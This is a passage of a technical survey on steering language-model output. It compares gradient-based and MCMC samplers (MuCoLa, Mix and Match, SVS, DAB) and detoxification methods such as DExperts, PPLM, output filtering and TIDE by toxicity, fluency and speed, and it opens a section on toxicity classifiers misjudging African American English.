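The projection undoes small steps. If two tokens have embeddings at 0 and 1, a move of 0.4 from the first is projected back to 0, while a move of 0.6 ends at 1. MuCoLa therefore increases the step size when a draft stops changing, to check whether the text has settled.

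#### Thresholds in place of fixed weights

Penalties on different scales are hard to balance with fixed weights, so MuCoLa lets the user set a limit for each constraint, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. The energy is

E(x) = −log P(x) + Σ λᵢ(fᵢ(x) − εᵢ)

where fᵢ(x) measures how badly the text violates constraint i and εᵢ is the limit. The multiplier λᵢ starts at zero and changes during sampling:

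λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + s · (fᵢ(x) − εᵢ))

Suppose the limit is 0.1, the classifier's score is 0.6 and s = 1. The multiplier rises by 0.5 at each update, so the penalty for violating the constraint keeps growing. Once the score falls to 0.05, the multiplier shrinks by 0.05 per update. If all multipliers return to zero, only the fluency term remains. The method is intended to sample from the base model's distribution with the unacceptable texts removed, as rejection sampling with a strict cut-off would.

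To enforce a keyword constraint, MuCoLa uses a penalty that changes smoothly as a position's vector moves, which gives the sampler a gradient to follow. It converts the distances between the vector and all token embeddings into probabilities, so the keyword's probability rises as the vector approaches the keyword's embedding. The penalty is the negative log of this probability at one position, which MuCoLa selects at random with a preference for places where the keyword already fits. MuCoLa sets the penalty's upper limit just above its value for an exact match, so the text meets the constraint only if it contains the keyword.

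MuCoLa starts from random tokens and runs for up to 250 steps. If it repeatedly fails to converge, it returns an ordinary nucleus sample from the base model, which may violate the constraints.

#### Results with classifiers as constraints

To test detoxification, Kumar and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. MuCoLa's text had a toxicity probability of 0.088 and a perplexity of 29.9, compared with 0.118 and 38.2 for DExperts. Human readers saw almost no difference in toxicity. They judged MuCoLa's text less toxic in 8.5% of comparisons and DExperts' in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. They preferred MuCoLa for staying on topic in 22.5% of comparisons and DExperts in 19%.

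On 100 prompts, loosening the threshold from 0.01 to 0.5 raised the toxicity probability from 0.094 to 0.268, while perplexity stayed around 30.

The sentiment experiment tested the benefit of combining constraints. Kumar and colleagues trained one classifier on film reviews and another on Yelp reviews, then required positive sentiment from both. Three separate classifiers judged the 20-token outputs:

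| Method | Film-review judge | Yelp judge | Mixed-data judge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 46.7% | 47.7% | 61.3% | 38.6 |
| DExperts | 91.2% | 83.4% | 95.4% | 55.4 |
| MuCoLa, film-review constraint | 84.6% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 27.9 |
| MuCoLa, both constraints | 93.7% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 28.9 |

The second constraint raised the score from every judge and barely changed perplexity. Two of the judges were trained on the same kinds of review as the constraints, so the mixed-data judge gives the fairest comparison. On that judge, MuCoLa and DExperts score almost the same. MuCoLa's text was less varied, with a Dist-3 of 0.74 against 0.87.

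At 50 tokens, many of MuCoLa's texts became repetitive. One repeatedly mentioned being a big fan of *The Big Lebowski*. The noise schedule is a likely cause. MuCoLa multiplies the noise variance by a factor β that falls from 5 to 0.05, and ordinary Langevin dynamics with such a factor samples from exp(−E(x)/β) instead of exp(−E(x)). At β = 0.05, a text twice as probable as another gets 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight. The last steps are therefore closer to searching for the most probable text than to sampling, and Holtzman and colleagues had already found that such searches produce repetitive text. COLD's noise also ends far below the level its step size requires.

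#### Results with keywords

On CommonGen, 99.7% of MuCoLa's outputs contained all the required words. Their perplexity was 23.5, compared with 55.0 for COLD, and raters scored their fluency at 2.29 out of 3, between the scores for COLD and NeuroLogic. Some outputs contained all the required words but made no sense, such as "The bean pour bowl roast is a machine".

MuCoLa did better when the base model was already given the content to express. In English-to-German translation with required terms, it raised the share of terms included from 85.3% to 100%, while the BLEU score stayed at about 33.

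MuCoLa lets users add any constraint, but the constraints may conflict. When Kumar and colleagues asked for positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90% of the time. It is also 15 to 20 times slower than left-to-right decoding, because every revision of the draft takes a forward and a backward pass.

### Mix and Match: proposing words and testing them

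*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) samples without gradients. Its sampler changes one discrete token at a time, so it can use any program that scores a text, including one that counts certain verbs. It needs no new training if suitable classifiers already exist.

The proposals come from BERT, a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. To compute the fluency energy, the program hides each token in turn, adds up the logits that BERT gives to the hidden tokens, and negates the sum. The other energy terms are the classifier's score, the number of tokens that differ from a source text, and the difference in meaning from the source.

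Each step works as follows:

1. The sampler hides a token at a random position.
2. It draws a replacement from BERT's prediction for that position.
3. It computes the energy of the old and new texts.
4. It accepts or rejects the change with a Metropolis-Hastings test. After a rejection, the old text stays.

The chance of acceptance is

min( 1, exp(E(old) − E(new)) · q(old word) / q(new word) )

where q is BERT's probability for each word at the hidden position. The first factor favors texts with lower energy. The second corrects for BERT proposing some words more often than others.

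Suppose the task is to make "The food was okay" more positive, and BERT proposes "good". The classifier term has a weight of 2, and each changed word costs 1.5:

| | "okay" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency energy | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| Chance of being positive | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Classifier energy, −2 ln(chance) | 2.41 | 0.45 |
| Cost of changed words | 0 | 1.50 |
| Total energy | 12.41 | 11.75 |
| BERT's probability for the word | 0.10 | 0.30 |

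The new sentence's energy is 0.66 lower, so it should be e^0.66, or 1.94, times as common as the old one. But BERT proposes "good" three times as often as "okay", so the acceptance chance is 1.94 × 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.65. For the reverse change, the formula gives more than 1, so the sampler always accepts it.

When the sampler picks this position, the chance of moving from "okay" to "good" is 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.194, and the chance of moving back is 0.10. If the chain is at "good" 1.94 times as often as at "okay", equal numbers of moves go each way and the proportions stay correct. This property is called detailed balance, and it holds even when Z is unknown.

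#### Rewriting and generating text

Mireshghallah and colleagues first changed the sentiment of 1,000 Yelp sentences. In one, the sampler changed the food from "ok" to "wonderful" and the service from "among the worst" to "among the finest", and left the other words alone. With a heavy penalty on edits, it changed 1.8 tokens per sentence and reached the target sentiment 82.9% of the time. Two systems trained for this kind of task changed about four tokens per sentence and reached the target about 80% of the time. Giving the classifier more weight raised the sampler's success rate to 90.0%, but lowered BLEU against human rewrites from 19.7 to 15.8.

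Small edits can change a text's meaning. In a task about giving characters more agency, "mary needed new shoes" became "mary got new shoes", which describes a different event.

The sampler can also continue a prompt, starting from a row of masked tokens. With 20-token continuations, an outside classifier found the intended sentiment in 65.9% of the sampler's texts and 57.6% of PPLM's. The sampler's own classifier found it in 96.3% of the same sampler texts, so much of the apparent control came from that classifier's errors. Readers preferred the sampler's fluency to PPLM's in 71% of comparisons at 12 tokens, 63% at 20 and 47% at 50. In a topic test, they preferred the sampler to FUDGE in 63.5% of comparisons, although FUDGE used more topical words.

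A 20-token text took 8 seconds, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE. Revising an existing sentence took 3 seconds.

### Whether the samplers reach their target distributions

Mix and Match has a valid acceptance test, so it would sample from its stated distribution if it ran long enough. But it makes only 8 to 15 passes over the text, and chains that change one token at a time can mix slowly, which means they take a long time to move between very different texts. To turn "New York" into "Los Angeles", the sampler has to pass through something like "New Angeles". If that intermediate text has 10 more units of energy, and BERT assigns the old and new words equal probability, the sampler accepts the change about once in 22,000 proposals.

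Qin and colleagues saw signs of slow mixing when they tried Mix and Match on their rewriting task. It kept far more of the old ending than COLD did but scored worse on an automatic measure of coherence, and they concluded that the sampler gets stuck near its starting point. Too large a penalty on edits could produce the same pattern, so slow mixing may not be the only cause.

COLD and MuCoLa would not sample from the right distribution even if they ran forever. Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) point out in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* that COLD samples from a distribution over logits, not the original distribution over texts. MuCoLa's projection breaks the conditions that make Langevin dynamics valid.

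MuCoLa can sample tokens in the wrong proportions because it uses the energy's gradients without comparing the energies. Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings at 0 and 1, and the energy's gradient is zero at both. MuCoLa evaluates gradients only at token embeddings, so it moves by noise alone and spends half its time at each token. That is correct if the two energies are equal. If the second token's energy is 5 units higher, the first token should appear 99.3% of the time, but MuCoLa still spends half its time at each. An accept-or-reject test would correct this error by comparing the energies.

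*Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) measured the samplers' errors on a toy language model with two tokens, small enough for the true distribution to be computed. COLD's samples were far from that distribution. MuCoLa's came fairly close for some step sizes but never matched it. In unconstrained sampling from GPT-2, the energy of MuCoLa's samples fell at first, then levelled off away from the true average.

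Smaller steps are not a practical fix. Du and colleagues analysed a related sampler that draws real tokens directly, without an acceptance test. For simple quadratic energies, its distribution approaches the correct one as the step size α shrinks, but the time it needs grows at least exponentially. The lower bound on that time contains a factor of the form exp(c/α), so halving α squares the factor, for example from 100 to 10,000.

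All three methods also fix the number of tokens in advance, so at best they sample from texts of one length. COLD generates 10 or 20 tokens, and the base model then finishes the sentence. For translation, Kumar and colleagues ran MuCoLa at 11 lengths and kept the version with the highest average log-probability per token. These remedies work, but they add steps that are not part of the energy function.

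### Samplers with a correct acceptance test

Amini and colleagues tried to fix the continuous approach with structured Voronoi sampling (SVS). SVS divides the embedding space into one cell per token, containing the points closest to that token's embedding, and spreads the token's probability over its cell. Any point then corresponds to a token, so the sampler can move freely without a projection.

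SVS uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the draft as a particle with momentum. The energy jumps at the border between cells. A particle with enough speed crosses into a cell of higher energy and slows down, while a slower one bounces back. Amini and colleagues prove that this satisfies detailed balance, but the exact calculation requires the size of every cell under a bell-shaped weighting. These sizes are too hard to compute in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so SVS treats them as equal. Du and colleagues consider this implausible for real language models, so SVS is not exact either.

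Du and colleagues' sampler instead proposes real tokens. At every position, it uses the gradient to estimate how each replacement would change the energy, and is more likely to choose replacements that lower the energy and lie close to the current token. A Metropolis-Hastings test then corrects for the errors in these estimates. The sampler changes many positions at once while the draft is still random, then switches to one position at a time.

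Both groups tested their methods by asking a GPT-2 model tuned on restaurant descriptions to write about one of seven types of food:

| Method | Correct food type | Perplexity | Distinct words (Dist-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 12% | 5.1 | 0.40 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 0.39 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 0.26 |
| Langevin dynamics with Voronoi cells | 91% | 14.3 | 0.24 |
| SVS | 92% | 13.9 | 0.22 |
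| Du and colleagues' combined sampler | 99% | 5.2 | 0.20 |

The most accurate sampler also gave the best control, with perplexity close to that of the unsteered model. This supports Du and colleagues' view that earlier methods lost fluency partly because they sampled incorrectly, not only because control and fluency conflict. But the test covers fewer than 150 short texts per method in a very narrow domain, and the corrected samplers repeated more words. SVS and plain Langevin dynamics had nearly equal results, which suggests that most of SVS's gain came from the cells rather than its handling of borders.

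### Returning to left-to-right generation

*Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) takes a different approach to fluency. Its method, DAB, has the base model write every draft from left to right. After each complete draft, DAB computes the gradient of the constraint score with respect to the draft's tokens and uses it to sample, for each position, a "guide" token that would improve the score. The guide sequence may be ungrammatical, but DAB never outputs it. The base model then writes the text again, with a penalty on tokens whose embeddings are far from that of the guide token at the same position. DAB repeats the cycle and returns the draft that best satisfies the constraint.

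The closest earlier method, BOLT (2023), also biases left-to-right generation but adjusts continuous bias vectors through many small gradient updates. Pynadath and Zhang compared the methods on positive sentiment, detoxification and keywords:

| Method | Positive sentiment, Yelp classifier | Perplexity, sentiment | Average maximum toxicity | Keyword included | Perplexity, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
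| COLD | 0.52 | 15.9 | 0.27 | 100% | 242 |
| MuCoLa | 0.84 | 34.8 | 0.27 | 100% | 475 |
| BOLT | 0.75 | 9.9 | 0.26 | 99.1% | 32 |
| DAB | 0.89 | 11.8 | 0.21 | 99.0% | 23 |

The benefit of writing left to right is clearest in the keyword test. COLD and MuCoLa always included the word, but a grammar classifier gave their sentences average scores of only 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.73 for DAB. MuCoLa's perplexity of 475 is far higher than the 23.5 that Kumar and colleagues measured on CommonGen. The prompts and keywords differed, and the new test used a BLEU-like word-overlap score as the constraint instead of MuCoLa's distance measure, so the comparison may be unfair to MuCoLa.

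DAB produced 23.2 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT. BOLT has to run gradients back through the whole generation process because each bias vector affects all later tokens. DAB takes the gradient only with respect to the finished draft.

DAB does not sample exactly from its stated distribution, because it draws the guide tokens with a single uncorrected step and the base model always takes the highest-scoring token when it rewrites the draft. Its results suggest that a sampler can produce fluent, well-controlled text without being exact, as long as a left-to-right model writes the final version. Pynadath and Zhang tested only one external constraint at a time, so their results do not show how well DAB handles several at once.

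## Toxicity reduction compared with its cost in fluency and speed

A fair comparison of steering methods needs one base model, one set of prompts and one classifier. Liu and colleagues ran such a test with GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each:

| Method | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 |
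| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 |

PPLM's figures come from 1,000 of the prompts because the method was so slow.

DExperts removed the most toxicity and raised perplexity about as much as DAPT did. The size of its two small models mattered little. When each had 355 million parameters instead of 774 million, toxicity probability was 0.125 and perplexity was 32.5. The smallest pair, at 124 million each, lowered toxicity probability slightly further, to 0.118, but raised perplexity to 38.2.

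GeDi had the second-lowest toxicity but more than doubled perplexity. Some of that increase may come from the repetition penalty of 1.2 that GeDi's creators recommend. PPLM ran without one. The penalty lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared, including harmless ones like "the". Consistent with this, GeDi's output had the highest share of distinct single words in the test (0.62, against 0.58 for plain GPT-2).

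Simpler methods had achieved much less on the smallest GPT-2, for which Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts without steering. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs lowered it only to 0.43, adding a learned bonus to the logits of non-toxic tokens to 0.39, and training the model with "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels, as in CTRL, to 0.44. DAPT lowered it to 0.23. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, steered or not, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

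### What human readers noticed

Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare DExperts with other methods on 120 of the prompts. They used two pairs of continuations per prompt, or 240 pairs for each other method, with one continuation in each pair coming from DExperts. Three people judged which continuation in each pair was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more relevant, or rated the two as equal.

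Readers judged DExperts' text less toxic than each rival's more often than they judged it more toxic. But its margin over plain GPT-2 was only about 10 percentage points, whereas toxicity probability had fallen by 39 points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because toxicity probability reflects the worst of 25 continuations, while a reader compares two single texts. If about 3% of GPT-2's continuations are toxic, the lowest average rate that fits its score, most pairs contain no toxic text and readers have little difference in toxicity to judge.

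The readers rated DExperts as fluent as plain GPT-2, so a rise in perplexity from 25 to 32 was apparently too small for them to notice. DAPT, PPLM and DExperts therefore have perplexities too similar to be a good basis for ranking their fluency. GeDi's perplexity rose much more, to 60, and GeDi also received low human fluency ratings in later tests by Zhong and colleagues.

### Generation time

Three studies timed the methods on their own hardware:

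| Study and unit | Unsteered | GeDi | DExperts | PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, seconds per continuation of up to 20 tokens | 0.094 | 0.276 | 0.186 (small), 0.240 (medium), 0.334 (large) | 25.4 |
| Krause and colleagues, seconds per token | 0.060 | 0.095 | – | 3.116 |
| Gehman and colleagues, seconds per continuation of up to 20 tokens | 0.2 | – | – | 14 |

DAPT took the same time as the unsteered model. DExperts took two to three and a half times as long, depending on the size of the expert and anti-expert. When these were medium-sized, DExperts was slightly faster than GeDi, whose guide is the same size. The version of DExperts with only an anti-expert took 0.248 seconds.

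In the first study, PPLM took 25.4 seconds per continuation, 270 times as long as unsteered GPT-2. At that rate, generating all 250,000 continuations in the full test would have taken one GPU about 73 days. DExperts takes less than a day to generate the same number, and unsteered GPT-2 takes about six and a half hours.

Absolute times cannot be compared across the rows. GPT-2 Large took less than 0.005 seconds per token in the first study, while GPT-2 XL, with twice the parameters, took 0.060 seconds in the second. The most likely reason is that only the first group generated many texts in parallel. Gehman and colleagues describe a script that generates text this way for plain GPT-2. If only the base model benefited from parallel generation, that may also explain why PPLM's slowdown was 52 times in the GeDi study and 270 times in the DExperts study.

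The ratio for GeDi also varies, from 1.6 to 2.9, probably because the GeDi paper used the same guide size with a base model twice as large. A small guide adds proportionally less computation as the base model grows, so both GeDi and DExperts should slow larger models proportionally less than they slow GPT-2 Large.

FUDGE took at most 15 minutes to generate Yang and Klein's 420 topic texts, or about two seconds each. TRACE adds about 10% to decoding time, while MuCoLa makes decoding take 15 to 20 times as long.

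### Why PPLM's results disagree

PPLM barely changed GPT-2's toxicity in the DExperts comparison, yet it had the best score of any method in Gehman and colleagues' study, at 0.17. Welbl and colleagues obtained an intermediate result with a 1.4-billion-parameter model of their own. All three scores are for non-toxic prompts, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Welbl and colleagues |
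|---|---|---|---|
| Base model for PPLM | GPT-2 Medium, 355 million parameters | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | Transformer-XL, 1.4 billion |
| Continuations per prompt | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Sampling | ten most probable tokens | nucleus, p = 0.9 | nucleus, p = 0.9 |
| Updates per token | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Step size | 0.02 | 0.20 | 15 |
| Toxicity probability, unsteered | 0.48 | 0.520 | 0.44 |
| Toxicity probability, PPLM | 0.17 | 0.518 | 0.25 |

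The number of continuations explains part of the gap. A score of 0.17 from ten continuations corresponds to at most 0.37 from 25, and PPLM's 0.49 on toxic prompts corresponds to at most 0.81. Welbl and colleagues measured 0.25 and 0.76 with 25 continuations, which is compatible with the earlier results. The 0.518 is above the 0.37 limit, so at least 0.15 of the difference must have another cause.

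Differences in sampling may partly explain why PPLM failed on GPT-2 Large. Restricting the choice to the ten most probable tokens probably excludes many offensive words even without PPLM. The unsteered figure of 0.48 comes from a smaller GPT-2 with nucleus sampling and 25 continuations, so it does not show what GPT-2 Medium would have scored under PPLM's conditions. By the same arithmetic, even the smaller model would have scored as low as 0.23 with ten continuations if all prompts were equally risky. PPLM itself may therefore have done little to lower the score to 0.17. But sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because PPLM did reduce toxicity with nucleus sampling in the third study.

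The remaining possible explanations are the larger base model and the way Liu and colleagues adapted PPLM to it. They retrained the toxicity classifier to fit GPT-2 Large's longer hidden vectors, then chose the step size and number of updates by trying several values on only 20 prompts, too few to measure toxicity reliably. Their step size was ten times that of the earlier study, which should have strengthened the steering rather than weakened it. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6, so the updates were changing the text, but apparently not making it less toxic.

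DAPT also did worse on the larger model, scoring 0.23 on the smallest GPT-2 and 0.360 on GPT-2 Large with the same sampling and number of continuations. Larger models may be harder to detoxify, or the two training runs may have differed in some unreported way.

None of the studies changed one setting at a time, so this account is an inference. Most plausibly, PPLM can reduce toxicity moderately, the 0.17 figure exaggerates its effect, and the 0.518 figure reflects a poor adaptation to GPT-2 Large. The intermediate result also comes from a team that included Dathathri, PPLM's first author, who presumably knew how to tune it.

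### Drawing several texts and filtering them

The same study tested a much simpler alternative. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four texts and returned the first that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, they returned the one with the lowest score. They also trained new models on filtered web text, using Perspective API to choose the documents. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05 and left 22% of the data:

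| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictly filtered training data | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Filtered output, up to four texts | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Filtered training data and output | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Filtering the output was far more effective than PPLM, and adding PPLM to the combination in the last row changed neither figure. Filtering, like reranking, works well here because most of the base model's texts already have the desired attribute.

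A perfect filter would have done even better. If one continuation in five is toxic, all four attempts are toxic only once in 625 cases, so the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 is about 0.04. Most non-toxic prompts lead to toxic continuations much less often than one time in five. The remaining 0.05 must therefore come mainly from a few very risky prompts or from disagreements between the filter's classifier and Perspective API.

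Filtering takes at most four ordinary generations plus four runs of the classifier, which is close to the three and a half times ordinary generation that DExperts takes with its largest models. The four texts can be generated at the same time, which would keep the delay for the user short. DExperts' score of 0.128 is higher than filtering's 0.05, but the base models and their training data differ, so this does not prove that filtering is better. Still, detoxification comparisons need filtering as a baseline, and the DExperts comparison did not include it.

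### High scores after detoxification

When scores are this low, the texts still flagged as toxic may not actually be toxic. Welbl and colleagues collected human ratings for 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. Because high scores were so rare, they included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this when calculating averages.

On average, human toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. However, human raters considered far fewer of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these high-scoring texts were false alarms, and many mentioned identity groups. The estimate for all three methods combined is very uncertain because only three of its 300 texts scored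 that high.

The automatic scores also became less useful for ranking texts. Their rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.49 for the unsteered model to 0.35 with output filtering and 0.17 with both training data and output filtered, although it was 0.59 with PPLM alone. Once a method's toxicity probability is down to 0.02 or 0.03, a further reduction may only mean that it avoids more of the classifier's false alarms.

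### The cost of filtering the training data

Strict filtering made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss per token rose to roughly that of a model less than a third of its size (417 million parameters) trained on unfiltered data. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting on the smaller dataset, so the narrower range of text is a more likely cause than the smaller amount of text.

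The filtered model's loss rose most on text that Perspective API scores as toxic. On documents with scores of 0.5 or more, loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52, or from a perplexity of 14 to 34. On documents with scores below 0.1, it rose from 2.30 to 2.47, or from a perplexity of 10 to about 12. Filtering is partly meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but a toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's hidden states was also less accurate, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.73 instead of 0.78. This could weaken methods that rely on a model to recognize its own toxic output.

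The model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, also fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% of the smaller unfiltered model. A milder filter, which removed documents scoring above 0.2 and kept 85% of the data, lowered accuracy only to 48.5% and reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.28.

Human raters noticed little loss of quality in short continuations. Ratings for grammar differed from those of the unsteered model by at most 4%, and ratings for comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt by at most 1%. PPLM's ratings are somewhat inflated because Welbl and colleagues removed its degenerate texts, those with very low n-gram diversity, before the evaluation.

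Loss is a poor way to detect damage from filtering the output. If a filter accepts texts of a certain kind only once in 100 attempts, those texts become up to 100 times rarer, but the total loss on each one rises by at most ln(100), or 4.6. Over 100 tokens this is 0.046 per token, which could easily go unnoticed. Welbl and colleagues prove the general version of this limit and warn that a model with a low loss can still produce bad samples on particular topics.

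### Contrasting a model's own layers

More recent work has moved from GPT-2 to newer open models. DSCD, from Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, resembles the version of DExperts that uses only an anti-expert, but it builds the anti-expert from the model's own layers. A transformer normally computes next-token probabilities from its last layer. Applying the same output step to an earlier layer gives a rougher prediction, and DSCD uses three of these:

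- The "toxic" layer is the one whose hidden states differ most between a safe and an unsafe response.
- The "safety" layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the toxic layer's.
- The "hallucination" layer is the one whose prediction differs most from the last layer's.

For each token, DSCD adds the probabilities from the toxic and hallucination layers, subtracts the safety layer's, and divides the last layer's probability by the result. For example, if the last layer gives two tokens 0.4 each and the results are 0.2 and 0.4, the ratios are 2 and 1, so the first token becomes twice as likely as the second. Like DExperts, DSCD uses a cut-off to protect fluency, considering only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

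The layer names are interpretations. The arithmetic is less principled than in DExperts. If the safety layer's probability exceeds the sum of the other two, the combined value is negative and has no logarithm, so the program must handle those tokens separately.

Dong and colleagues did not use RealToxicityPrompts. They gave the models adversarial requests from a dataset called SafeEdit and had a classifier judge whether each answer was safe. The table shows the average share of safe answers over five variants of the test, with an n-gram measure of fluency (higher is better) in brackets:

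| Model | Unsteered | DSCD, toxic layer found for each input | DSCD, fixed toxic layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 42.1% (7.82) | 57.9% (7.49) | 56.3% (7.00) |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 43.3% (7.22) | 51.3% (6.03) | 48.1% (6.17) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 57.5% (7.33) | 65.9% (6.87) | 62.1% (6.71) |

The gains were modest, and many answers remained unsafe. DINM, which edits the weights of the toxic layer, reached 95.2% on Llama 2 and 74.8% on Mistral, but with lower fluency (5.85 and 4.57). Combining the two raised safety further. SafeDecoding, which steers with an additional safety-tuned model, reached 59.6% on Llama 2.

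Small differences in these results should be read cautiously. For Llama 2, the unsteered model's percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 210, while those for the first version of DSCD correspond to whole numbers out of 135, so the two were probably tested on different numbers of prompts. The Qwen2 and Mistral comparisons do not have this problem.

DSCD needs no second model, so it should add little time. With a fixed toxic layer, the measured time rose from 76.9 to 80.5 seconds for Mistral and from 74.5 to 86.5 for Qwen2. For an uncensored version of Llama 2, it rose from 65.9 to 69.5 seconds in one measurement but fell from 66.0 to 56.5 in another. Differences in answer length could explain the inconsistency.

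These percentages cannot be compared with the DExperts results because SafeEdit tests whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, while the older test measures whether GPT-2 continues a sentence without abusive language.

### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

A closer successor to the DExperts test comes from Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. Their method, TIDE, leaves both the weights and the decoding rule alone and changes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. It works as follows:

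1. TIDE generates a continuation and has Perspective API score it.
2. It adds small random noise to the prompt's embeddings, generates another continuation and scores that one too. It does this 8 or 16 times, depending on the model.
3. It uses the changes in score to estimate which direction in embedding space lowers toxicity.
4. It moves the embeddings a fixed distance in that direction and repeats the process until a continuation scores below 0.5.

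TIDE estimates the slope without gradients from the model or the classifier. Suppose the embedding is a single number, the current score is 0.8 and the noise scale is 0.1. A random draw of +1 moves the embedding by +0.1 and lowers the score to 0.7, so the estimated slope is (0.7 − 0.8) / 0.1 × 1 = −1. A draw of −0.5 raises the score to 0.85, so the estimate is (0.85 − 0.8) / 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The average slope is negative, so TIDE increases the embedding to lower the score. The shifts are small enough that the nearest tokens are still those of the original prompt.

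The main test used 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, three continuations per prompt and a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its most probable token. Saglam and Kalogerias reran all rival methods and rescored their output, which avoids the problem of old Perspective API scores. RAD steers with a separate reward model that scores possible continuations, and SASA with a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the model's own representations. Each cell gives toxicity probability over three continuations, followed by perplexity under a larger model of the same family:

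| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.639 / 4.1 | 0.617 / 3.5 | 0.295 / 4.3 |
| DExperts | 0.562 / 4.2 | – | – |
| GeDi | 0.250 / 7.5 | – | – |
| SASA, strength 100 | 0.621 / 4.2 | 0.629 / 3.6 | 0.289 / 4.3 |
| RAD, strength 75 | 0.066 / 6.3 | 0.098 / 5.2 | 0.067 / 5.3 |
| TIDE | 0.003 / 5.5 | 0.060 / 5.2 | 0.003 / 4.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B was almost as toxic as GPT-2 Large on these prompts, despite being much newer and larger. Both are pretrained models without safety training. On ordinary openings from Wikipedia, the toxicity probability without steering was only 0.003 for Llama and 0.014 for GPT-2.

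DExperts, which clearly performed best in 2021, had almost no effect here, while GeDi still worked. The temperature is probably the reason. If the program applies a temperature of 0.1 before DExperts truncates the distribution, the nucleus usually contains a single token, so the expert and anti-expert have no effect. Saglam and Kalogerias give a similar explanation for SASA, and their second test supports it. At a temperature of 1.0, with 25 continuations per prompt, SASA lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.991 to 0.443. They did not run DExperts in that test, so its poor result applies only to nearly deterministic decoding.

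TIDE's near-zero scores overstate how well it reduces toxicity, because its stopping rule uses the same classifier and 0.5 threshold as the evaluation. Detoxify, an open classifier that TIDE did not use for steering, gives a more independent comparison. On GPT-2, the average maximum toxicity was 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD at similar perplexity. The two were nearly tied on Llama, at 0.123 and 0.127, but TIDE kept a clear advantage on Qwen3, with 0.091 against 0.237.

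The comparison also omits simple filtering as a baseline. At a temperature of 1.0, TIDE averages the scores of eight continuations for each version of the embeddings, or 72 continuations per update and about 160 per prompt for GPT-2. With this setting, it reached a toxicity probability of zero, while perplexity rose from 7.7 to 14.0. If half of the ordinary continuations were toxic, drawing about 50 and keeping those that Perspective API scored below 0.5 would yield 25 acceptable ones, also with a toxicity probability of zero. Filtering would need far fewer continuations, and the text would be as fluent as the base model's non-toxic output.

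At low temperature, TIDE took on average 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 and 9.0 on Llama, compared with 0.6 and 1.0 for RAD. Because TIDE stops early on easy prompts, it finished half of the prompts within 1.6 seconds on GPT-2 and 3.3 on Llama. RAD requires a trained reward model, while TIDE requires no training but calls a toxicity classifier many times per prompt.

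## Harm to minority dialects and to text about minority groups

Nearly every detoxification method depends on human judgments of toxicity, either through a classifier or through text that people have sorted into toxic and non-toxic. People who label online comments often mistake African-American English (AAE) for abuse, and real abuse often mentions minority groups. A classifier learns to associate both AAE and mentions of these groups with toxicity, so a method that uses it to steer away from toxic text can also steer away from the dialect and from any mention of the groups.

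### How the labels go wrong

African American English (AAE) has a consistent grammar of its own, in which "he be working" describes something he does habitually. Over 30 million people speak it, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Some of its everyday words sound offensive to outsiders. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in AAE means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and its equivalent 6%.

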